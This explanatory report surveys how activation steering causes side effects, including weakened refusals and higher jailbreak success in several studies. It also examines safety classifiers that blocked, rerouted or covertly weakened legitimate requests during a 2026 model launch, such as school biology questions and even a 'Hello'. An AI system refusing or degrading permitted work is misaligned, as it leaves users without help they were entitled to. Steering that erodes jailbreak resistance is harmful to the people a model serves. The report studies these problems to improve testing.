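Here *h* is the activation at some layer, *v* is the steering direction, scaled to length one, and *α* is the strength. The factor *n̄* adjusts for activations being larger in some layers than in others. A big enough push may disturb a model whatever its direction, so the tester should repeat the sweep with a random *v* of the same length. If the random direction does as much damage as the steering direction, the damage probably comes mostly from the size of the push, not the behaviour being steered.

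The other control is to prompt the model for the same behaviour. A developer could do this instead of steering, so steering needs an advantage over prompting, such as a stronger effect or fewer side effects.

### SteerScope

Yang and colleagues built a test suite called SteerScope to make these comparisons for 23 methods, including prompting and retraining as baselines. They argue that earlier suites each cover only part of the problem. AxBench, for example, tests steering towards 500 concepts but checks only two side effects, loss of fluency and of relevance to the question. SteeringSafety mainly measures how steering one safety-related behaviour changes others.

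SteerScope follows AxBench in steering models to bring a given concept into their answers. The researchers tested the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of the open model Gemma 2, and ran most adjustable methods at 14 strengths. A judge model scored how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. Besides this concept score, the suite has 14 metrics. Eleven cover side effects: relevance, fluency, language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, exact instruction-following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones. The other three cover performance in other languages and dependence on training data.

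The table gives some of the results for the larger model on English prompts. Each method is set to the strength that gave it the best overall score, and each column shows the change from the unsteered model on a two-point scale.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| One fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
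| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| S-PSR | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Three trained steering methods, S-PSR, HyperSteer and ReFT-r1, had almost the same intended effect, but ReFT-r1 lost nearly three times as much relevance as S-PSR. The random direction did almost nothing, so the measurement is unlikely to have caused the losses in the other rows.

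The choice of prompt also affects how steering compares with prompting. A-PSR, a steering method that adjusts its strength from token to token, had nearly the same effect as the fixed prompt. It reduced relevance less than half as much as the prompt did, but it reduced fluency more. The fixed prompt told the model to include the concept even if the answer made no sense. Tailored prompts written by another model did much less damage than the fixed prompt. A developer who compared A-PSR only with the fixed prompt could easily conclude that steering was better than prompting.

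The study's main finding is that no activation steering method beat the tailored prompt without doing more damage, as measured by a score that combines all eleven side effects. But the prompt works at only one strength, and steering can produce a stronger effect. On the 9B model, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.30 points across all 500 concepts, while the side-effect metrics worsened by an average of 12% of their range. Someone who needs the stronger effect may still prefer steering.

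Side effects were often worse outside English. On the 2B model, HyperSteer's intended effect was about the same in English (0.79) as across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish (0.80 on average). But the loss of relevance rose from 0.34 in English to 0.72 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency rose from 0.16 to 0.45. A company that checked only the intended effect in those languages would have missed these losses.

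SteerScope's task is to include a concept in the answer whether or not it fits the question, so some loss of relevance is to be expected. The judge's ratings are also imprecise. When AxBench checked the same judge and scoring prompts, the judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about as well as the humans' ratings correlated with each other. Averaging thousands of answers reduces the random part of this error, but not any consistent bias in the judge's ratings.

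### What a composite score can hide

SteerScope's combined side-effect score is

$$\text{composite}=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}D_j$$

where *D*ⱼ is the loss on metric *j*, as a share of that metric's range. If steering took a model from a perfect score in mathematics to zero and changed nothing else, the composite would be 1/11, or 0.09. That is lower than the 0.11 and 0.12 that A-PSR scored on the two models. Improvements can also cancel losses. If steering makes a model refuse fewer harmless requests and answer equally many more harmful ones, those two metrics contribute nothing to the composite.

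Yang and colleagues tested whether their main finding depended on the equal weights by drawing a million random sets of weights. When every set of weights was equally likely, in more than 99.8% of draws no other method beat the tailored prompt on both effect and side effects. When a few metrics received most of the weight, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. The finding is therefore fairly reliable for someone who cares about all eleven side effects, but less so for someone who cares about only one or two, as the maker of a maths tutor might.

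AxBench's overall score, which SteerScope uses to choose strengths, handles severe losses better. It is the harmonic mean of concept expression, relevance and fluency, and it is zero if any of them is zero. An answer with full marks for concept and relevance but none for fluency therefore scores 0, where an ordinary average would give it 1.33 out of 2. But this score mixes the intended effect with the side effects. A fluent answer scores 1.5 if it fully addresses the question but barely shows the concept, and also if it fully shows the concept but barely addresses the question.

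A metric can mislead if it doesn't separate intended changes from unintended ones. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* examined steering meant to reduce social stereotypes. In models that had only been pretrained, steering suppressed stereotypical outputs, as intended. In fine-tuned models, which are closer to what people use, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes, but the aggregate metrics hid this difference.

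Testers should publish the loss on every metric at each strength and identify the largest one. They should also avoid averaging over many steering directions if the product will use only one. SteerScope averages its figures over as many as 500 concepts, which makes sense for comparing methods, but a company needs to know what its own direction does.

### Can side effects be predicted?

Measuring every side effect takes a lot of work, so it would help to know in advance which ones to look for. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered many behaviours one at a time and measured how each intervention affected a list of 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, initiative and refusal. They tested three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and could reliably steer between 47 and 52 of the behaviours, depending on the model.

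For each of those, the researchers first found the range of strengths at which the model still wrote normally. They then steered the model at five strengths within that range and generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each strength. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. For each pair of behaviours, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores on each prompt and averaged the slopes. This took about 128,000 answers per model.

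Steering one behaviour significantly changed an average of 22 to 33 others, after correction for thousands of comparisons. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of steering strengths. Random directions typically changed scores by only about 0.007, so side effects this large clearly come from the steering directions. But many of them are harmless. The strongest pattern, which accounted for about 64% of the variation, was a shift between elaborate and terse answers, and whether that makes an answer worse depends on the user. The measured changes are also averages over prompts, so they can obscure prompts where the answers got worse.

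Steering a model towards one trait can change another, and Ong and colleagues found that these side effects are not symmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. Developers often try to predict side effects from the cosine similarity between steering directions, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposites. Cosine similarity is symmetric, meaning that it gives the same value whichever of the two traits is steered, and no symmetric measure can predict both effects correctly when their signs differ. The best symmetric measure in the study explained at most 23% of the variation.

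Their alternative needs only ordinary, unsteered text. It uses two tools fitted to between 1,288 and 2,039 answers. One is a matrix *W* that predicts how an activation at the steered layer will look four or five layers later. The other is a set of probes, where each probe *r*ⱼ is a direction that indicates how strongly behaviour *j* is present. The forecast for steering behaviour *i* is

$$\hat M_{ij}=\langle Wv_i,\;r_j\rangle$$

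The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is large and positive when the transformed steering direction points towards behaviour *j*. For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction of change right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

The forecasts are accurate enough to help decide what to test first, but they can't replace the test. For newly steered behaviours, they had a rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured side effects, compared with 0.83 to 0.91 between two halves of the measurements. They were also worse at finding the largest side effects than a simple list of the behaviours that steering usually changes most. The measurements also depend on a judge model. A second judge model agreed closely with it, but blind human ratings reproduced its ordering on only four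 of fifteen headline behaviours.

### Three kinds of specificity

Steering is specific if it changes only what the developer wants to change. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three kinds. General specificity means steering leaves fluency and unrelated abilities intact. Control specificity means it preserves behaviour closely related to the target. Robust specificity means it also preserves this related behaviour on unusual inputs, such as jailbreaks.

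They studied steering that makes a model refuse fewer harmless requests. The steered model should still refuse harmful ones. They applied five methods to four models and compared each steered model with its original. The safety scores below come from a guard model's ratings of the answers. Ranges cover the five methods, and changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on direct harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks (unsteered score) |
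|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4 to +10 | −10 to +1 | −19 to −30 (55%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +4 to +10 | −3 to +5 | −5 to −18 (60%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +16 to +32 | −8 to +1 | −8 to −15 (92%) |
| Gemma 2 2B | +9 to +18 | +4 | −10 to −16 (60%) |

With one exception, the methods largely preserved knowledge, mathematical ability and fluency. They also mostly preserved safety on direct requests, but every method made every model less safe under jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé describe the loss for Llama 3.1 8B as 35% to 55%, which is a share of its starting score of 55%.

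The steering in the table was designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests, and versions without that protection gave similar results. One method, partial orthogonalization, removes from the steering direction whatever it shares with the model's direction for genuine refusals. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B still lost 25 points of safety under jailbreaks. It also lost one point on knowledge and three on direct harmful requests, and gained two on mathematics, so the average of the four changes is a loss of only about seven points.

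Goyal and Daumé's suggested explanation is that when a jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless to the model, the model's activations move towards those for harmless requests. Steering that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests would then also make it more likely to answer the disguised one.

The jailbreak test combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreaks. The resulting 2,500 prompts aren't independent, so the exact losses are uncertain, but all 20 combinations of model and method showed a loss. It's less clear how much of the loss is specific to steering. A prompt that made the models equally willing to answer harmless requests might also have made them more vulnerable to jailbreaks, and comparing steered models only with unsteered ones can't rule this out.

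### Safety losses from steering for other purposes

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses on direct requests. They built steering directions from harmless examples only, as a developer who wants a more useful model might. One direction made the model more compliant, and the other made it write in JSON, a structured data format. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 400 harmful requests, with no jailbreak.

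Compliance steering raised Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% of requests, while its refusals of harmless requests fell only from 2 in 100 to none. JSON steering has no obvious connection with safety, but it raised Llama 2 7B's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%, while the share of valid JSON outputs rose from 61% to 74%. Compliance steering also raised the success rate of an automated jailbreak against Llama 2 from 77% to 95% of requests.

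Goyal and Daumé may have seen smaller losses on direct requests because they chose each steering strength partly by how well the model still refused harmful validation prompts. Xiong and colleagues found that including harmful prompts when building the steering direction reduced the damage. Their steered models' word choice changed mostly in the first few tokens of an answer, where a model usually starts to refuse or comply. A developer who checks only whether the JSON is valid would miss these changes.

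Steering can also make a model safer by accident. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested directions for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Steering strength ranged from −1.5 to 1.5, with negative values pushing the model away from the trait. The judge that scored the answers labelled incomprehensible ones separately. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50.

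The next table gives the average absolute change for the four Qwen models, in percentage points. Templates A and B are two standard jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Direct harmful requests | With template A | With template B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

A test that used only direct requests would have missed most of the effect on the three larger models. A direction that made the Qwen models more resistant to jailbreaks also made them refuse harmless requests much more often, and one that made them less resistant reduced those refusals.

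### Does similarity to refusal predict the damage?

Li and colleagues attribute these effects to the overlap between each steering direction and the model's refusal direction, which they computed by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. In every model above 3 billion parameters, a steering direction's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering changed one jailbreak's success rate, compared with 2% in the 3B model.

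This appears to conflict with Ong and colleagues, who found no positive correlation between similarity to the refusal direction and the measured effect on refusal. The results may differ partly because Li and colleagues measured success rates under a jailbreak that targets refusal, while Ong and colleagues scored refusal on mostly ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues also analyzed few steering directions. Their reported correlation and p-value for the 3B model imply about nine, and a strong correlation among nine points can easily reflect something else those directions have in common.

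Li and colleagues also ran a more direct test by removing the part of each steering direction that pointed along the refusal direction. If overlap fully explained the effect on jailbreaks, this should have removed nearly all of it, but the average effect fell by only about 15% to 25% in the models above 3B. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers restore the missing part. Either way, developers can't assume that a steering direction is safe because it overlaps little with the refusal direction, and they still need to measure refusals with and without jailbreaks.

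### A perfect score from refusing almost everything

*TRACE* reports an extreme side effect from one of the methods it compares with its own. Its own method edits activations only when they match a pattern associated with harmful responses, while the other method simply adds the refusal direction. Adding the refusal direction eliminated harmful answers for all three models on both datasets, but it also raised the refusal rate on prompts the models had originally answered safely from between 23% and 85% to between 92.7% and 100%. Some of those prompts may themselves have been harmful requests that the model had deflected politely, but it is hard to see how a product could work with so many refusals.

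The results for Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset also allow a comparison at equal effect. The harmful-answer rate covers only prompts that originally produced a harmful response, and the refusal rate covers only those that originally produced a safe one.

| Method | Harmful answers | Refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 85.4% | 30.7% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 59.2% | 30.9% → 35.6% |
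| Refusal direction added | 0% | 31.0% → 92.7% |
| CAST (steers only on certain prompts) | 70.9% | 30.5% → 42.7% |
| *TRACE* | 59.2% | 30.7% → 31.3% |

The safety reminder and *TRACE* left exactly the same share of harmful answers, but the reminder raised refusals by 4.7 points and *TRACE* by only 0.6. Selective steering therefore did better than a prompt on refusals, the opposite of SteerScope's general finding. However, *TRACE* missed one of its four limits on text quality in this setting, as it did in two of the other five settings, so comparing refusals alone leaves out some of its side effects.

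Every prompt in that column had originally produced a harmful response, but only 85.4% of the new unsteered answers in the first row counted as harmful, either because the model sampled different text or because the judge was different. On the other dataset, the figure for Qwen3-8B was 63.4%. A tester who assumed the unsteered rate was still 100% would have credited the safeguard with improvements that happen without it.

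### From small open models to deployed ones

All of these models are open and have at most 32 billion parameters. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so only the developer of a closed commercial model could repeat the experiments on it.

There's little sign that side effects disappear as models grow. SteerScope's combined score for A-PSR was about the same on Gemma 2's 2B and 9B versions. Ong and colleagues found that steering one behaviour changed about 22 others on Gemma-3-4B and 32 on Gemma-3-12B. Li and colleagues say that larger models are more sensitive, and in the Qwen family the 3B model was the least affected by jailbreaks combined with steering. But the effect with template A was smaller at 32B than at 14B, so the trend isn't steady. These comparisons are within two model families and can't establish what happens in a much larger model with different safety training.

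The rates probably generalize poorly to other models and products. Goyal and Daumé used the same five methods and the same prompts on each model they tested, but the loss of safety under jailbreaks ranged from 5 to 30 points across models. A commercial product may also have classifiers that block harmful answers that steering has made the model more willing to give. Users would then see less harm than the model alone would cause, but the product would depend more heavily on those classifiers. A gentler intervention, such as the activation capping that Anthropic tested on open models, might cause fewer side effects than adding a vector at every token.

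The results from small models suggest what a developer should check. JSON steering weakened refusals, and some safety losses barely appeared on direct requests but were large under jailbreaks. Testing only the intended effect and general ability would have missed both problems. The developer should run these checks on the model it will release, at the strength it will use, with and without the product's other safeguards.

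## Measure the blocking and rerouting of legitimate requests

Classifiers leave most answers unchanged, but they cause harm when they block a legitimate request or send it to a weaker model. A tester needs to know how often this happens and how much the user loses when it does. The frequency is easy to misread because it depends heavily on which requests the tester counts.

### Prompts that only look dangerous

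XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, was one of the first tests of over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten features that might lead a model to mistake them for dangerous ones. Some use a word that can also have a violent meaning, as in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Others ask about historical events or the private details of fictional characters. Another 200 prompts look similar but are unsafe, so a model can't do well by answering everything. Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts with its original system prompt and 14% without it, so the system prompt's safety instructions probably caused most of the refusals.

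OR-Bench (Cui and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of test prompts. One language model produced toxic prompts and rewrote them to sound alarming without asking for anything harmful, and a panel of models removed any that still seemed unsafe, leaving 80,000 prompts. A harder subset contains about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, so high refusal rates on it are partly a result of that selection.

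Newer datasets cover more situations. FalseReject (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 16,000 prompts in 44 categories, along with model answers that developers can use for training, and *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds multi-turn conversations. In 2026, several groups instead counted refusals on ordinary exam questions and work tasks, after Claude Fable 5 declined many of them.

The refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound alarming is a poor estimate of how often a model refuses harmless requests in ordinary use, where such prompts are rare. Suppose a chatbot refuses 20% of XSTest-style prompts and 0.1% of all other harmless requests. If one in 200 harmless requests resembles an XSTest prompt, the chatbot refuses about 0.2% of harmless requests overall.

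The error can also go the other way, because a classifier may block requests that don't look alarming. In June 2026, Fable 5's classifiers blocked a question about natural selection in giraffes. XSTest has no school biology, so a product could get a perfect score on it and still be useless to a biology student. Tests of the model's own refusals have the same gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports very low over-refusal on subjects such as user wellbeing and bias, while the product's classifiers were diverting most questions about biology.

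### When most alarms are false

Most of the requests a classifier flags can be harmless even if its false-positive rate is low, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a company screens a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier flags 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. That is 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the flagged requests are harmless.

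If *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, *s* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are correct}=\frac{b\,s}{b\,s+(1-b)\,f}$$

The next table applies this formula to the same classifier with different mixes of requests.

| Harmful requests | Correct alarms per million requests | False alarms per million requests | Share of alarms that are correct |
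|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 2,500 | 99.5% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 5,000 | 2% |

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and finds that 99.5% of the prompts it flags are harmful. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful in actual use, the same classifier would flag about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one. That may still be worthwhile if each harmful request could lead to a catastrophe, but the developer should know how many legitimate users it is stopping.

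False positives take much less work to measure than misses, because reviewers only need to read the flagged requests. Suppose a classifier flags 60 of 10,000 randomly chosen requests, and reviewers judge 57 of the 60 to be harmless. The false-positive rate is then about 0.57%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.43% to 0.74%. To find the misses, reviewers would have to search the other 9,940 requests.

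### Claude Fable 5 at launch

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a new model to the public as Fable 5 and, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted organisations as Mythos 5. Fable 5 had new classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a competing model on another model's answers). In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to the older Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, and the user got a notice. Anthropic said that at least 95% of sessions had no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5.

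Anthropic made the biology filter broad on purpose because it was no longer sure that blocking only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, as it had done before, was enough. Its example was a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Without special training, the new model was better than dedicated protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. That skill could help someone design a treatment or a dangerous virus.

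Anthropic later said that a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months, so it chose to give unaffected users the model while it worked on the classifier. It said precision was difficult because medical research and weapons research can involve the same steps. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Sophisticated attackers know about this overlap and can present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

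This is a reasonable argument for the policy, especially since biologists could still use Opus 4.8, but they were worse off than they would have been with an unguarded Fable 5.

The unsigned *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gives some idea of how broad the filter was. It tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic benchmark. The questions were the first 15 from each of eight subjects.

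| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| School biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| School mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so Fable 5's own safeguards almost certainly caused the blocks. The results are very strong evidence that the filter caught basic coursework. The report also emphasizes that Fable 5 blocked school biology more often than virology, but this is weak evidence of a real difference, because all four unblocked questions would fall in virology about 5% of the time even if both subjects had the same underlying block rate.

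Some users were switched to another model without asking about biology. Mike Famulare of the Institute for Disease Modeling reported that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session, according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Even "Hello" could trigger the switch, perhaps because the classifiers also scanned files and stored memory from his work on disease.

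### Choose the denominator

Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions could be accurate even if the classifiers blocked nearly every biology question. If biology came up in 4% of sessions, the classifiers could interrupt all of them and the total would stay below 5%. The figure is an average across users, and a biologist's rate could be closer to 100%.

Outside testers got higher rates because their questions were more technical than those in ordinary use. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long computer tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam.

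| What the tester counts | Share blocked or rerouted on Fable 5 at launch |
|---|---|
| All sessions | under 5% |
| Tasks in Artificial Analysis's index | about 8% |
| Questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test across many subjects | 9% |
| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam | about 35% |
| 15 school biology questions | 100% |

These figures don't contradict each other. Not all of them are false-positive rates, because sessions and some of the tasks may include requests the company had good reason to block.

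A rate per conversation can differ from a rate per request, even for the same users. Suppose that 5% of conversations have one flagged request, and that each conversation contains ten requests. The classifier then flags only 0.5% of requests. But according to Anthropic, after a switch the app stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. If the third request triggers the switch and the user doesn't change it back, Opus, the weaker model, writes eight of the ten answers in that conversation. Across all conversations, it would write 4% of answers, eight times the share of requests that the classifier flagged.

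Switching back doesn't always help, because the original request stays in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Anthropic suggests editing that request first. A tester who sends every prompt in a fresh conversation will miss these repeated fallbacks.

The most useful report gives the rate for all requests and for each field, with the number of cases. The overall rate shows how much the classifier affects the whole product, but someone deciding whether to use the model for medical coding or security work needs the rate for that field.

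### The hidden safeguards

At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards was invisible to the people it affected. It covered work on building the most advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers whose precautions might be weaker than its own.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the original policy, under which Anthropic would "limit effectiveness" by changing the user's prompt, steering the model's activations or using lightly retrained weights, instead of switching models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

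Those two percentages suggest that the effect on some customers could have been large. If the affected organisations had sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to roughly 30% of their requests. They were probably heavier users than average, which would lower the share, but it would still have been far above 0.03%.

When a safeguard weakens the answer to a legitimate request without telling the user, they may spend days looking for the fault in their own code, or abandon an idea that would have worked. They can't report the false positive because they don't know that the safeguard acted. A notice would let them rephrase the request, use another model or complain.

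Evaluators would have had a similar problem. A poor score on a test of AI research could have reflected either the model's ability or the hidden steering, and the responses would not have shown which. Random sampling would have done little to reveal the steering, because at a rate of 0.03%, a sample of 1,000 requests has a 74% chance of containing none that the safeguard affected. Even testers who chose requests likely to trigger the safeguard would have needed the model without it for comparison, and Anthropic gave that version only to selected partners.

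The policy drew a fierce reaction, and Anthropic changed it within 48 hours. The company kept the restriction but made it visible, with flagged requests going to Opus 4.8. The system card's changelog records the new behaviour on 11 June. Anthropic admitted that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, as the developer Simon Willison reported on his weblog. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought Anthropic should have dropped the restriction altogether.

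Evaluators can miss a switch between models even when it is visible. Claude Code recorded switches in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model wrote each answer. Anthropic also required all users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, partly to detect attacks and reduce false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because this retention requirement would have exposed its private questions.

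Anthropic's API makes counting easier. When a classifier declines a request, the response includes a refusal marker and the policy area, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, can then retry the request on a fallback model, but only if a classifier declined it. When the model itself writes "I can't help with that", Inspect treats the reply as an ordinary answer, so the tester needs a judge to find those refusals and should report them separately.

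### From the July return to Fable 5.2

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. When they returned on 1 July, Fable 5 had another classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in over 99% of cases, this classifier blocked a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compares the two releases on the same benchmarks. The score fell from 61.33% to 59.33% on software tasks that involved connecting systems, and from 69.67% to 50.33% on tasks that involved diagnosing faults from records of a running system. Mercor attributes the loss to the added safeguards. That is plausible, since inspecting a live system can resemble the early stages of an attack, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes made during the suspension. The score on a separate test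 of office work barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%, so a company that checked only that test would have concluded that the new classifier had no side effects.

The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, the largest announced reduction in false positives. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework were much more likely to get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

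That 85% reduction also indicates how imprecise the earlier filter was. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions. If it caught all those that the old classifier caught, about 85% of the old biology fallbacks were unnecessary under the company's revised rules. The true share was probably higher, because the new classifier still has a safety margin. But a relative reduction doesn't show how many false alarms remain. A fall from 4% of sessions to 0.6% and a fall from 0.4% to 0.06% are both cuts of 85%.

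Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with the same biology safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, adopted because the model was more capable, but also reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The cybersecurity safeguards allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

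Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, kept strong safeguards in both fields. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says organisations with legitimate cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through the company's expanded verification programmes. Verification can spare a hospital or a drug company many false alarms without loosening the filter for everyone, but it does less for a student or an independent researcher with no institution to vouch for them.

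The fallback model for biology requests has also changed, to Opus 5, while requests about offensive cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8. A better fallback reduces the harm from each false alarm even if the number of alarms stays the same, so a tester who counts only fallbacks would miss the improvement.

Users may also pay for a mistaken block. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model writes anything, including those blocked by the biology classifier. It does this to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It says the categories it charges for had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Cybersecurity isn't one of them, which suggests that its false-positive rate was higher.

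### What a blocked request costs

Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the classifiers had blocked. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) used this fallback throughout its tests because the refusal rate was high. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, as *The Batch* reported, and the model dropped from second place to 94th.

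The difference of 37.6 points is the share of questions that Fable 5's classifiers blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked at least that share. The harm was small for users with the fallback, because only 6.8% of the final answers were wrong and, by Kallus's upper limit, the fallback can't have caused more errors than that. More than a third of the questions went unanswered for users without the fallback.

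A developer who uses the API doesn't get the fallback automatically. By default, the API returns a refusal, and the developer has to set up a retry. The same classifier decision can therefore barely affect an app user but leave a developer without an answer.

A broad average can hide the performance lost to refusals in particular fields. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's main index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of the tasks were in the blocked fields.

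The results of Agents' Last Exam are harder to interpret. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that it completed itself and 17.6% of those in which a safeguard brought in Opus 4.8. We can't conclude that the safeguards lowered the pass rate on the diverted tasks by 5.2 points, because the two rates come from different tasks. The classifiers picked out tasks that looked like biology or cybersecurity, which might have been harder or easier than the rest for any model.

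OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 23.8% in the comparison with Fable 5's untouched tasks and 24.0% in the comparison that included the diverted ones. If those figures cover the same sets of tasks as Fable 5's, GPT-5.5 found the diverted tasks about as easy as the others, so difficulty alone is less likely to explain Fable 5's gap. But tasks that are equally hard for GPT-5.5 may not be equally hard for Fable 5. Opus 4.8, working alone, passed only 15.8% in the first comparison, so it may have found the diverted tasks slightly easier or benefited from Fable 5's work before the switch.

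Even if the whole 5.2-point gap were harm, it would apply only to the diverted tasks. If 35% of tasks were diverted, the loss across the whole test would be 1.8 points. Fable 5's published overall pass rate of 22.0% suggests a smaller loss of 0.8 points, because it fits the other two rates only if about 15% of tasks were diverted. The 35% figure may therefore include tasks that were excluded from the 17.6% figure.

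A tester would measure the harm by giving the diverted tasks to the same model with its safeguards off. Mythos 5 would have been suitable, but most outsiders had no access to it. They could still have run Opus 4.8 from the start of each diverted task to find out whether switching partway through was worse than using the weaker model throughout.

Later results for Fable 5.1 show how large such gaps can be. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores with and without credit for tasks that used a fallback, so readers can work out how many tasks the system solved with a fallback and how many it solved without one.

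| Benchmark | Solved without fallback | Solved with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 28 of 67 (42%) | 32 of 195 (16%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 211 of 244 (86%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |

The fallback was involved in nearly three-quarters of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench. The solve rate was 16% on those tasks and 42% on the rest, but this difference may overstate the harm because the classifiers may have diverted the hardest tasks. The fallback reduced the number of solved tasks by about 50 if Fable 5.1 would have solved 42% of the diverted tasks itself, and by none if it would have solved only 16%.

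The harm from a block also depends on when it happens. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports refusals on several biology benchmarks, and on most of them the majority came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, it had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. In 40% of these mid-analysis refusals, the model had opened a data file in a format common in single-cell biology. A scientist could lose that work, so LatchBio recommends turning on a fallback. The damage can spread when several agents work together. According to the unsigned MMLU report, one blocked request in Claude Code can halt the session that started it.

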